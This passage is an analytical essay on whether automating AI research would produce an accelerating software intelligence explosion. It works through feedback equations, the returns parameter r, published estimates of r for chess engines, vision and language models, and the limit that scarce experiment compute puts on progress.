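The infinity therefore depends on the assumption that improvement gets easier as the system gets smarter. Bostrom based this assumption on Moore's law and progress in software. If a system's ability doubles every 18 months under constant effort, each added unit of ability must take less effort than the one before.

Thorstad replies that effort was not constant, since chip research grew 18-fold, and that intelligence does not rise in proportion to hardware. The first point is weaker than he suggests, because the effort per added transistor still fell enormously. His second point is more serious. The illustration works only if intelligence itself doubled on this schedule, and neither Bostrom nor anyone else has shown that it did.

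Bostrom also gave more specific reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers might quickly simplify the first computer emulation of a human brain, or an AI might learn from a huge library or move to better hardware. Thorstad finds all this plausible but sees no reason to expect such gains to continue long enough for an intelligence explosion. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, had similarly objected that unused hardware and unread text can each provide a large gain only once.

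Bostrom also suggested that one missing software insight might be enough for an intelligence explosion, or that an AI might reach a level of general reasoning at which it could rapidly improve itself. Thorstad answers that these suggestions merely restate the hope of an explosion. Thorstad is right that Bostrom describes how an explosion could happen without giving evidence that it is likely.

### What the 2013 report left undone

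Yudkowsky asked for return curves but did not estimate any himself. He presented the task as an open problem and proposed three steps towards solving it. Researchers would first turn each writer's position into explicit curves, then put the curves into a common model, and finally use historical evidence to work out how probable each outcome is. He thought the project might need a doctoral thesis or a funded team. Even then, he expected only a few yes-or-no answers, and guessed that the earliest models would most likely produce the answer "Dunno".

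His evidence counts against the most pessimistic curves, on which each small gain in intelligence requires many times more hardware than the last. But it cannot distinguish a k of 0.9, at which self-improvement dies out, from a k of 1.1, at which it keeps growing. That would require measuring the returns to AI research itself, and researchers published the first estimates of those only years later.

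## Whether diminishing returns rule out accelerating growth

Improvements can get harder to find while the AIs that look for them get better at research. Growth then speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is larger.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with AIs that write research papers. Suppose one AI writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so that the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress is slowing.

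Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes 4.5. Two AIs write the three papers in a month and a half, and four AIs write the next 4.5 in just over a month. Each doubling still takes more papers than the one before, but it takes less time because the number of AIs grows faster than the number of papers needed. If this continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

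Growth accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last. If it takes exactly twice as many, twice as many AIs write them in the same time, and growth is exponential. *Why AI may not foom*, an older post on the forum LessWrong, reached the same condition by sorting possible improvements into tiers, each of which doubles the quality of the software.

### The feedback equation

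A more general version needs two assumptions. Let I be a system's intelligence, on any scale that starts at 1, and let E be the total research effort put into the system.

- Reaching intelligence I takes a cumulative effort of E = I^q. The larger q is, the faster the difficulty rises.
- A system of intelligence I supplies research effort at the rate I^m. The larger m is, the more extra research a better system gets done.

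By the first assumption and the chain rule of calculus, effort accumulates at the rate q × I^(q−1) × dI/dt. By the second, it accumulates at the rate I^m. Setting the two equal gives

dI/dt = I^(m−q+1) / q

Dividing by I gives the percentage growth rate, which is I^(m−q) / q. If m equals q, this rate is constant and growth is exponential. If m is smaller, the rate falls as intelligence rises. If m is larger, the rate rises with intelligence and growth is hyperbolic.

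Returns to effort diminish, in the economist's sense, whenever q is above 1. Suppose q is 2, so doubling intelligence takes four times the total effort. Suppose also that the first system supplies one unit of effort a year.

| Rise in intelligence | Units of effort needed | Years if m = 1 | Years if m = 2 | Years if m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 2 to 4 | 12 | 4 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
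| 4 to 8 | 48 | 8 | 1.4 | 0.25 |
| 8 to 16 | 192 | 16 | 1.4 | 0.125 |

Returns diminish equally steeply in all three cases. With m = 1, growth is linear, and intelligence rises by half a point a year forever. With m = 2, growth is exponential, and with m = 3 it is hyperbolic, reaching infinity in the formula after two years. Diminishing returns alone therefore do not rule out an explosion. A critic who knows that q is 2, or even 10, still has to estimate m.

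### Why research effort can outgrow intelligence

If m is 1, a system twice as intelligent does twice as much research. But m can be higher, because the same advance can raise output in more than one way. Suppose an advance doubles the value of an hour's work by each copy of the system and halves the computing power each copy needs. The company can then run twice as many copies, each doing work worth twice as much, so total research effort rises fourfold and m is 2. The company could instead run the same number of copies at twice the speed, but it cannot do both on a fixed stock of chips.

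A high m is not guaranteed, because more intelligent systems may need more computing power, as larger models usually do. If doubling the value of each hour's work also doubled the computing power per copy, the company could run only half as many copies. Total effort would stay the same, and m would be zero.

Duplicated work and steps that must be done in sequence also lower m. Two researchers unaware of each other may make the same discovery, and some steps have to wait for others, so doubling the workforce usually less than doubles the rate of progress.

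### The returns parameter

Growth accelerates when m exceeds q, which means the ratio m/q is above 1. This ratio is the returns parameter, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling cumulative effort raises intelligence by a factor of 2^(1/q), which raises the rate at which the system does research by a factor of 2^(m/q). We can measure software efficiency by how fast the software does research on a fixed stock of chips, so efficiency doubles m/q times. Growth is exponential if r equals 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

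The ratio also avoids a problem with Felten's chess example, where the answer depended on the scale used for skill. If we replace I with its square, m and q both halve, so r stays the same. Researchers can therefore estimate r from how much effort went in and how much more research the improved software can do, without agreeing on a unit of intelligence.

The economics behind r is older than the debate about AI software. The economist Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, reviews what he calls semi-endogenous growth theory, which he helped to develop. Its central equation is

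growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the stock of ideas, measured by the productivity it allows, and R is the number of researchers. The parameter β measures how quickly further percentage gains get harder to find, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1, reaching a much higher A takes cumulative research roughly proportional to A^β, so β corresponds to q. In the usual version, people do the research, and long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. If AI does the research instead, R rises with A, and the feedback equation applies.

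Jones puts β at about 0.2 for Moore's law and about 3 for the American economy. If research effort had risen in proportion to A in each case, r would be 5 for chips and one-third for the economy. Progress in chips would then have accelerated while economic growth slowed, even though ideas got harder to find in both. The value of r for AI research has to come from data on AI, not from either of these figures.

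With no penalty for parallel work, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. Twice as much effort is available each time, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r−1) times as long as the previous one. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Effort compared with the previous doubling | Time compared with the previous doubling | Time to improve 32-fold | Time to improve about 1,000-fold | Time to improve about a million-fold |
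|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | 10 months | 4.5 years | 91 years |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 4 months | 6.3 months | 8.3 months |
| 3 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 2.4 months | 2.7 months | 2.7 months |

Ideas still get harder to find when r is 1.2. The tenth doubling takes about 181 times as much effort as the first, but the AIs finish it in about 11 days because they do research more than 500 times as fast as they did at the start.

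A penalty for parallel work could reverse this result. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of AI researchers yields only 1.68 times as much useful work. At the difficulty in the 1.2 row, each doubling time would be about 6% longer than the last instead of 11% shorter.

Exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Forethought suggests that progress might stay close to exponential anyway if people restricted AI research whenever it sped up alarmingly and lifted the restrictions when it slowed, much as governments imposed and removed lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

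r determines the shape of the curve but not its speed, and the months in the table come entirely from the assumption about the first doubling. *Why AI may not foom* assumed exponential growth but got a far slower pace. In its scenario, 80 years of research lead to an AI in 2080 that equals all the world's AI researchers. One more year of research would then improve the software by about an eightieth, so a doubling would take more than half a century. As a commenter objected, this depends on an arbitrary starting date. If we count only the last 20 years of research, the same method gives a doubling time of about 14 years.

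### Roth's toy model

The computer scientist Aaron Roth reasoned his way to a sceptical conclusion with a very similar model. He let a system do research at a rate equal to its intelligence, and let its intelligence be some function of all the research done so far. If intelligence is proportional to research, it grows exponentially. Roth thought this unlikely, because it means that research has no diminishing returns at all. He then tried functions whose returns do diminish:

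- If intelligence is the cube root of research, it grows roughly as the square root of time.
- If it is the square root of research, it grows linearly.
- If it is research to the power of two-thirds, it grows roughly as the square of time.
- If it is the logarithm of research, it is still below 17 after a million steps.

Roth concluded that the usual story of an exponential explosion holds only if designing intelligence is one of the rare tasks without diminishing returns. His mathematics is right. In the notation above, he set m to 1, so the power in each of his examples is r, and each r is below 1. He noted in a postscript that any power above 1 makes intelligence infinite in finite time.

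A reader replied that a power of 1 is the extreme case only if each new idea adds a fixed amount to a system's ability. Many ideas make a program more efficient by some percentage, however efficient it already is. If a program starts with an efficiency of 1 and each idea adds 0.1, a hundred ideas raise its efficiency to 11, but if each idea adds 10%, they raise it to almost 14,000. In the second case, r could stay above 1 even if later ideas took far more effort than earlier ones. The reader's example was semiconductors, whose performance grew much faster than research spending.

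Roth agreed that feedback at least this strong is more plausible if breakthroughs multiply ability, and said he had not thought of this simple point. Neither picture is true by definition, so only data can show how much effort each further improvement in AI takes. The exchange also shows how easily people misunderstand each other about diminishing returns. When r is 1.2, each unit of effort adds more efficiency than the last in absolute terms, but each successive percentage gain takes more effort. A critic who measures percentage gains, as Bloom and colleagues did, will correctly report that ideas are getting harder to find, and a proponent can correctly predict acceleration from the same numbers.

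### Where the objection succeeds

If r is below 1, software-only feedback slows down, as the critics say, but it does not stop. Naam's sequence of AIs approached a ceiling because each generation started from scratch, whereas here research accumulates and efficiency keeps rising without limit. The early gains may come quickly. In Forethought's example with r at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Forethought compares this, very roughly, with the recent yearly improvement of the best AI systems from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. Progress that starts at this pace could carry AI well past human ability even as it slows.

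Logarithmic returns are much more damaging to the case for accelerating growth. Roth's system would need about 370 billion steps to reach an intelligence of 30. In Felten's version of the argument, design skill rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, which rules out even exponential growth. But logarithmic returns rule out acceleration only if one more point on the intelligence scale adds little to research. If each extra point multiplied the rate of research by a fixed factor, as Elo points multiply the odds of winning, the feedback could still be exponential or faster even if intelligence grew only as the logarithm of effort.

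Even accelerating growth stops when it reaches a ceiling. A commenter on *Why AI may not foom* pointed out that, for a given task and machine, some program is the most efficient possible. A program that is already 25% as efficient as the best one can double its efficiency only twice. This rules out unlimited growth from software. Whether it also rules out a large burst of growth depends on how close current programs are to the ceiling, which the commenter did not estimate for AI. An AI may also change the task, for example by finding a different way of learning, so the ceiling for one method need not apply to the next.

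All three cases assume a fixed stock of chips. If machines can also do all the work of building more machines, steeply diminishing returns to research no longer prevent acceleration, because each new idea raises the output of every machine, and that output is used to build more machines. Jones finds that growth explodes when machines replace people both in research and in the production of goods. If there is a best possible idea, the machines reach it in finite time, and after that their number grows only exponentially. This kind of growth depends on building factories, which takes time, so it supports an explosion over years or decades more than one over months.

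### Newman's comparison with companies

Steve Newman's *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023) uses a parable to argue that accelerating growth is not inevitable. A small manufacturer spends its profits on research, which lowers its costs and raises its profits, until it makes everything on Earth and starts supplying other planets. No real company has done this, because a dollar of research may bring back less than a dollar. In Newman's example, a firm that spends $10 million a year on making widgets pays $5 million for a process that is 3% more efficient. The process saves $300,000 a year, so the firm needs over 16 years to recover the cost.

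Newman is right that a feedback loop can fade out and that the mathematics does not make an explosion inevitable. But his figures depend on how widely the company can use the idea. A firm that spent $1 billion a year on widgets would save $30 million a year and recover the same $5 million in two months. Economists call ideas nonrival because any number of people can use one at the same time. An AI company can likewise apply a better algorithm to every copy of its system. Companies also stop growing for reasons that have little to do with returns to research, such as competition law and the difficulty of managing a large staff.

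Newman gives other examples of feedback that reached a limit. Teachers train teachers without runaway growth in brilliance, and an invasive species spreads quickly until it has filled the available territory. He observes that in billions of years no such process on Earth has gone completely out of control. This is good evidence that a limit exists, but the limits in his examples differ greatly. An invasive species may fill a continent before it stops, with serious consequences for the species already living there.

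Newman also estimated that AI able to do every research task might be like multiplying the number of people working on AI by about 100. He expected the pace of progress to increase by much less than that, partly because the extra researchers would lack the computing power to test their ideas. In the feedback equation, the hundredfold increase is a one-off jump that would shorten the first doubling but not change r, so it could not turn a slowing process into an accelerating one.

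He proposed several signs to watch for, above all how fast AI improves compared with how fast research spending grows. This is the right comparison, but he drew the doubtful conclusion that needing exponentially growing investment to keep progress going is evidence against a takeoff. While people do the research, exponential progress needs exponentially growing effort at any constant value of r, including values well above 1. Suppose cumulative effort doubles every two years and software efficiency doubles every year. Then r is 2, and progress would accelerate once AI supplied the effort, even though steady progress had needed ever more investment when people did the research.

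Newman's overall position was more cautious than his title suggested. He thought strongly superhuman AI researchers might produce rapid acceleration within months or years, or rising difficulty might prevent this. He later told readers that he mainly wanted to show that acceleration is not inevitable.

### Inferring too much from high returns today

Proponents can make the opposite mistake of concluding that growth will accelerate without limit because r is above 1 today. The infinities in the tables above come from holding r constant forever. Forethought accepts that r must fall to zero at the physical limits of what a fixed stock of chips can do, where more research would bring no improvement. It could fall below 1 long before that if the easy gains run out.

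The size of an explosion therefore depends on how quickly r falls. If r starts at 1.5 and drops by 0.25 with every doubling of software efficiency, it reaches 1 after two doublings, and progress starts to slow when software is only four times as efficient as at the start. If it drops by 0.05 instead, acceleration lasts for ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement. By then a doubling that used to take a month takes about a week, and progress slows only gradually from that peak. At 0.01 per doubling, acceleration would last for 50 doublings, or about fifteen orders of magnitude, which is more than the twelve that Davidson and colleagues guessed software has left.

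A measurement of r at one moment cannot distinguish between these three cases. Measurements over several years might, if precise enough to show a trend, but they would still come from AI research at or below the human level. Forethought sees no good reason why the limit would be just above the first AIs that can do all AI research, because humans are presumably not the most intelligent beings possible. That is a reasonable argument against a very low ceiling, but it leaves open whether r will stay above 1 for two more doublings or for twenty.

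The formula may also be wrong, because a constant r assumes that every doubling of effort brings the same number of doublings in efficiency. Forethought defends this assumption partly by comparison with manufacturing, where the cost of items such as solar panels and transistors has fallen by a steady percentage with each doubling of total production, sometimes over several orders of magnitude. People often attribute such gains mainly to practice in production rather than to research, but solar panels and transistors may be closer to AI because research spending on both also grew exponentially. Forethought acknowledges that a different relationship between effort and efficiency could overturn its analysis. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds suggestive but very uncertain evidence of returns high enough for acceleration. It argues that the data and models are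 weak, and that targeted experiments would do more to settle the question.

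## How much AI software improves per unit of research effort

Software-only feedback accelerates only if the returns parameter, r, is above 1. Since 2024, researchers have estimated r for several kinds of software, and most of their central estimates lie between 0.8 and 1.9. The two newest estimates, from autumn 2026, are almost exactly 1.

### From two growth rates to r

To estimate r, researchers divide the number of times a kind of software doubled in efficiency over some period by the number of times the total research effort put into it so far doubled. Suppose a program became 16 times as efficient in four years, which is four doublings, while its research staff grew steadily from 1,000 to 2,000. Suppose also that people had put in 2,000 person-years of work before the period began. The staff averaged 1,500 over the four years, so they added 6,000 person-years and brought the total to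 8,000. Total effort therefore doubled twice, and r is 2. Dividing by the single doubling in staff size would incorrectly give 4.

This correction is unnecessary if effort has grown by the same percentage every year for a long time, because the cumulative total then grows at that rate too. Researchers can then divide the logarithm of efficiency's yearly growth factor by the logarithm of effort's. If efficiency triples every year while effort doubles, r is log 3 divided by log 2, or about 1.6. Most recent estimates for language models use this shortcut.

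### The estimates from 2026

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) estimates r at 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. Here, software improves by reducing the computing power an AI needs to do a given task at a given standard, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips. The paper pools four measurements and concludes that software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient every year. It measures research effort by staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022.

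If parallel work carries no penalty, an r of 1.07 means that each doubling of efficiency takes about 4% less time than the one before. At the bottom of the range, each doubling takes 2.3 times as long as the last, so progress soon becomes very slow. At the top, each takes a third less time than the last. The central figure favours the proponents, but the margin is too small to be much evidence for either side.

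A month earlier, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) had arrived at a value of 1 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They assumed that training efficiency and research effort each triple every year, counting both computing power and people as research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues then asked how much research speeds up as AI gets better, since companies have not yet automated all of it. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and calculated that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. That works out at 9% per point, or less if the engineers exaggerated,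 as Cunningham and colleagues think they probably did. On these figures, the critics are right that the acceleration does not yet sustain itself, although the benefit per point seems to be rising.

### Chess programs, image recognition and language models

The research group Epoch AI produced the main earlier estimates, which Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho published in 2024. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls their work the most detailed study to date of returns to software research. Epoch AI summarises the results in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*

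Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho got their best data from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers estimate the gain in Elo rating from every update. They converted each gain into the extra computing time that would have improved play by the same amount, and measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83, which slightly favors the critics, but the margin of error includes 1.

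Epoch AI had much less data for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error) and two kinds of software for solving mathematical problems. For each, it knew only the average rate of improvement over several years and roughly how many people had published in the field. It started from a wide range of possible values and adjusted it to fit this single data point. All four median estimates were above 1, but none was significantly so in the statistical sense. Epoch AI gave the chess estimate more weight and did not consider the evidence for a software-only explosion strong.

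The March 2025 Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson was more favourable to the proponents. It compared efficiency doublings with the growth of research inputs in several fields, and Tadepalli lists its range for r as 1 to 4. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) used a central value of 1.2. Both draw heavily on Epoch AI's 2024 estimates, so their agreement adds little independent support.

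In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill measured effort by the number of published papers and added language models to the comparison. Their estimate of 1.89 for language models is the most favorable to the proponents, and even the low end of its range is just above 1. The table compares the main estimates, again with no penalty for parallel work. Most of the ranges are 90% or 95% intervals.

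| Software and year of estimate | Central r | Range | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs, 2024 | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 15% longer |
| Computer vision, 2025 (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 11% shorter |
| Computer vision, 2025 (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 13% shorter |
| Language models, 2025 | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 28% shorter |
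| Language model training, September 2026 | 1 | none given | the same |
| Running costs, October 2026 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 4% shorter |

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate what would happen if Ho and Whitfill's figures held after AI took over all AI research. They average the results for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models to get an r of about 1.4, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as today.

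That timetable depends both on r and on how much adding researchers speeds up progress. The averages imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which would mean that each researcher becomes more productive as others are added. Tadepalli's model rules this out because researchers duplicate one another's work. If doubling the researchers made progress only 1.4 times as fast, the same r would take more than three and a half years to produce the tenfold speed-up.

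### How fast language models have become more efficient

The standard historical figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which Tadepalli uses as one of the four measurements. Ho's team compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a wide range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At the 8.4-month rate, efficiency rose about 2.7-fold a year.

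Newer estimates are higher, partly because some of them count improvements beyond the initial training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate of 3.5-fold a year and a tenfold estimate from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months, or about 6.3-fold a year. For running costs, the estimate from Tadepalli's preferred source is a 3.2-fold gain a year from software, with a plausible range of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. It is based on falling prices for models with downloadable weights.

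The choice between these figures can determine whether r is above or below 1. If research effort triples every year, a 2.7-fold annual improvement gives an r of 0.9, 3.5-fold gives 1.14, and tenfold gives 2.1. Tadepalli calculates that knowing how fast running costs truly fall would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, compared with only 24% for knowing all the other inputs.

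Estimating r from the recent tenfold pace also requires a recent growth rate for effort, because dividing by an older, slower rate would make r look too high. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year now that AI does part of the work.

### People, papers and chips as measures of effort

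The number of researchers is a poor measure of research effort because useful ideas often come from outside the group being counted. For example, modern language models rely on residual connections, a technique inspired by work in computer vision, so a count of papers on language misses the people who developed it. A company's headcount leaves out academic research and includes employees who do no research.

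These omissions matter if the number of people left out grew at a different rate from the number counted. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies, in which case estimates of r based on company figures are too low. If effort across the whole field had grown by 50% a year, Tadepalli's pace of improvement would give an r of 2.3 instead of 1.07.

Leaving out computing power distorts the estimates in the opposite direction. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, while its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold. An estimate based on staff alone attributes to them discoveries that may have depended on larger experiments. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate that counts both, giving computing power two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending. By this measure, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year and training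 efficiency threefold, which gives an r of about 0.95.

Even this figure describes a period when staff and chips increased together, whereas in software-only feedback the number of chips stays fixed. Under one common assumption about how the two combine, Ho and Whitfill would cut every estimate by two-thirds, reducing the 1.89 for language models to 0.63. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that an r above 1 is not enough for such an explosion if extra researchers cannot make up for a lack of computing power.

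### Cheaper systems and more capable ones

Most estimates of r measure training efficiency, but the feedback loop depends on how much research the finished systems can do. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can spend the savings on a more capable model, which may cost as much to run as the old one. Nobody knows how many extra researchers that improvement is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, but call this assumption questionable.

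The estimate of r could be too low, since perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one. It could also be too high. Ho and Whitfill suggest that intelligence may have grown much more slowly than effective compute, in which case r would be lower when measured in intelligence.

Tadepalli estimates two returns. One is the r of 1.07 for running costs, and the other is for capability, defined as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Cheaper AI helps little if people still have to do some essential tasks. But if AI learns new tasks without becoming cheaper to run, the same chips have to cover more work. In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1.

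Tadepalli estimated the return for capability using data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Since 2023, this length has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. Each doubling would let AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. The resulting return is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

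Capability therefore looks like the smaller obstacle, although the range for its return also includes 1. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and the return for running costs was the lower of the two in 80%. The 49% depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so the figure is not the probability of an explosion. Better-than-human research judgement enters the model only as a gain in efficiency, which may understate its value.

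### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates treat software efficiency as rising over time regardless of how much computing power is used. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to trace to particular inventions the total gain in language models' efficiency between 2012 and 2023, which was about 22,000-fold by the 2024 study's figures.

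In one study, researchers trained small language models, removed improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computing power the models needed to perform equally well. Most improvements saved less than half the computing power. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold gain in efficiency, but the improvements overlapped, and all of them combined gave only 7.9-fold. Adding estimates from other research for better data and for techniques the study did not test still left the total below 100-fold.

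Much of the gap comes from the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale. In the experiments, it was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolation to the computing power of 2023 puts the efficiency gain from switching to an early Transformer at 352-fold. Training on more data relative to model size, which researchers adopted in 2022, contributes a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale. Improvements that do not depend on scale bring the total to about 3,360-fold.

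An old invention can look like years of new progress. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each piece of text, with a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers. Compared with an LSTM, however, the efficiency of such models appears to rise by 63% a year, even if nobody invents anything, because companies keep training larger ones.

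On a fixed stock of chips, that apparent progress would stop. The improvements that do not depend on scale total only about 2.6-fold over 11 years, or 9% a year. If that were the true pace, Tadepalli's method would give an r of about 0.1, and software-only feedback would fade almost at once.

This figure is probably much too low. It leaves out better training data and all progress since 2023, including reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It also excludes the whole benefit of the Transformer, although a fixed stock of chips would not prevent a similar discovery. A company limited to today's chips already trains at a very large scale, so a new design that works best at that scale would help it immediately. The company would lose only the further gains from adding chips. The 352-fold figure is also uncertain, since the largest models in the experiments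 had about 29 million parameters, which is tiny by 2023 standards.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large scales, but they attribute this to companies expecting more chips every year and therefore looking for methods that would work well on larger machines. If the supply of chips were fixed, companies would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. AI researchers might then keep making progress without more chips, but no estimate of r yet measures how fast that progress would be.

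## Whether scarce computing power for experiments would stop the acceleration

Software-only feedback adds researchers but no chips, and AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers can run 1,000 experiments a month, and AI then gives it a million researchers. They will plan each experiment better than one person would, but the company will still get only 1,000 results a month and may learn little more from them than it did before.

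Tom Davidson considers this the best objection to a software-only explosion and discusses it at length in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Once the company had got all it could from every experiment, its progress would slow, because improvements get harder to find. If a shortage of experiments stops the company from raising its monthly effort, then at an r of 1.2 each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.78 times as long as the last.

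### Production functions

Economists use production functions, formulas that give the output from any mix of inputs. Let L be research labour and K the computing power for experiments, both equal to 1 today, and let Y be the pace of progress before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights is

Y = √K × √L

If progress grows with the square root of labour, ten times the labour on the same chips makes progress about 3.2 times as fast, and a hundred times the labour makes it ten times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses this formula to calculate that AI has to speed up researchers four- to ninefold for software to improve two to three times as fast.

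Under the Cobb–Douglas function, research effort has no ceiling, but acceleration requires a higher r. Doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort only 1.41-fold, so r has to exceed 2 instead of 1. If chips have two-thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, r has to exceed 3.

Cobb–Douglas belongs to a larger family of functions with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

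Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to wages, a cost-minimising company will use about σ% more chips per worker. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At exactly 1, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas.

Suppose σ is 2, so ρ is ½. With K fixed at 1, the pace of progress is (½ + ½√L)². A hundredfold increase in labour makes progress about 30 times as fast, and the pace rises without limit as labour grows.

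If σ is ½, then ρ is −1 and the pace is 1/(½ + ½/L). More labour shrinks the second term in the brackets, but the first term, which represents the chips, stays at ½. A hundredfold increase in labour therefore makes progress 1.98 times as fast, and no amount of labour can more than double the pace. The table gives the pace for several elasticities, relative to today's.

| Research labour, compared with today | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.5 |
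|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 times | 266 | 32 | 10 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 million times | 250,000 | 1,000 | 24 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | no ceiling | 32 | 5.0 | 2 |

### Epoch AI's case for a bottleneck

Ege Erdil, who helped produce the 2024 estimates of r, and Matthew Barnett raised this objection in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They thought a software-only explosion was about as likely as not if research depended only on researchers' effort. But they expected research to also need data from experiments, and the two inputs to be at least partly complementary.

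Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they used a 2014 study's estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing. In the table, a σ of 0.7 caps the pace at five times today's. They concluded that an explosion would end before software had become even ten times as efficient.

Erdil and Barnett also pointed out that, among the kinds of software they compared, AI had the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest improvement in efficiency, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but as they acknowledge, it does not show how well researchers could substitute for experiments. Finally, they noted that better programming tools and laboratory equipment had already automated much of research without dramatically accelerating it. That argument has weakened since AI companies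 began to report faster progress in 2026. They called a software-only explosion unlikely, but thought the evidence too poor to rule it out.

### Two opposite estimates

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. As computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, they measured how much more of it the companies used per employee.

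The response was strong, and it implied a σ of 2.58. On this estimate, researchers can easily make up for a shortage of chips.

But leading models also grew enormously, and researchers may learn little about a huge model from testing a tiny one. Whitfill and Wu tried a second version that used the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. They calculated this number by dividing the company's computing power for research by the amount it uses for training. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of these large experiments also rises.

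An example with invented numbers shows how the same data can support both answers. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and companies respond by using 100 times as much of it per researcher. A tenfold change in relative price has produced a hundredfold change in the ratio of computing power to researchers, so σ is 2. But suppose the largest training runs also become 100 times as big. Each researcher then has as many frontier-sized experiments as before, but each one costs ten times as much relative to wages. The companies have not replaced any of these costlier experiments with researchers, so σ is 0.

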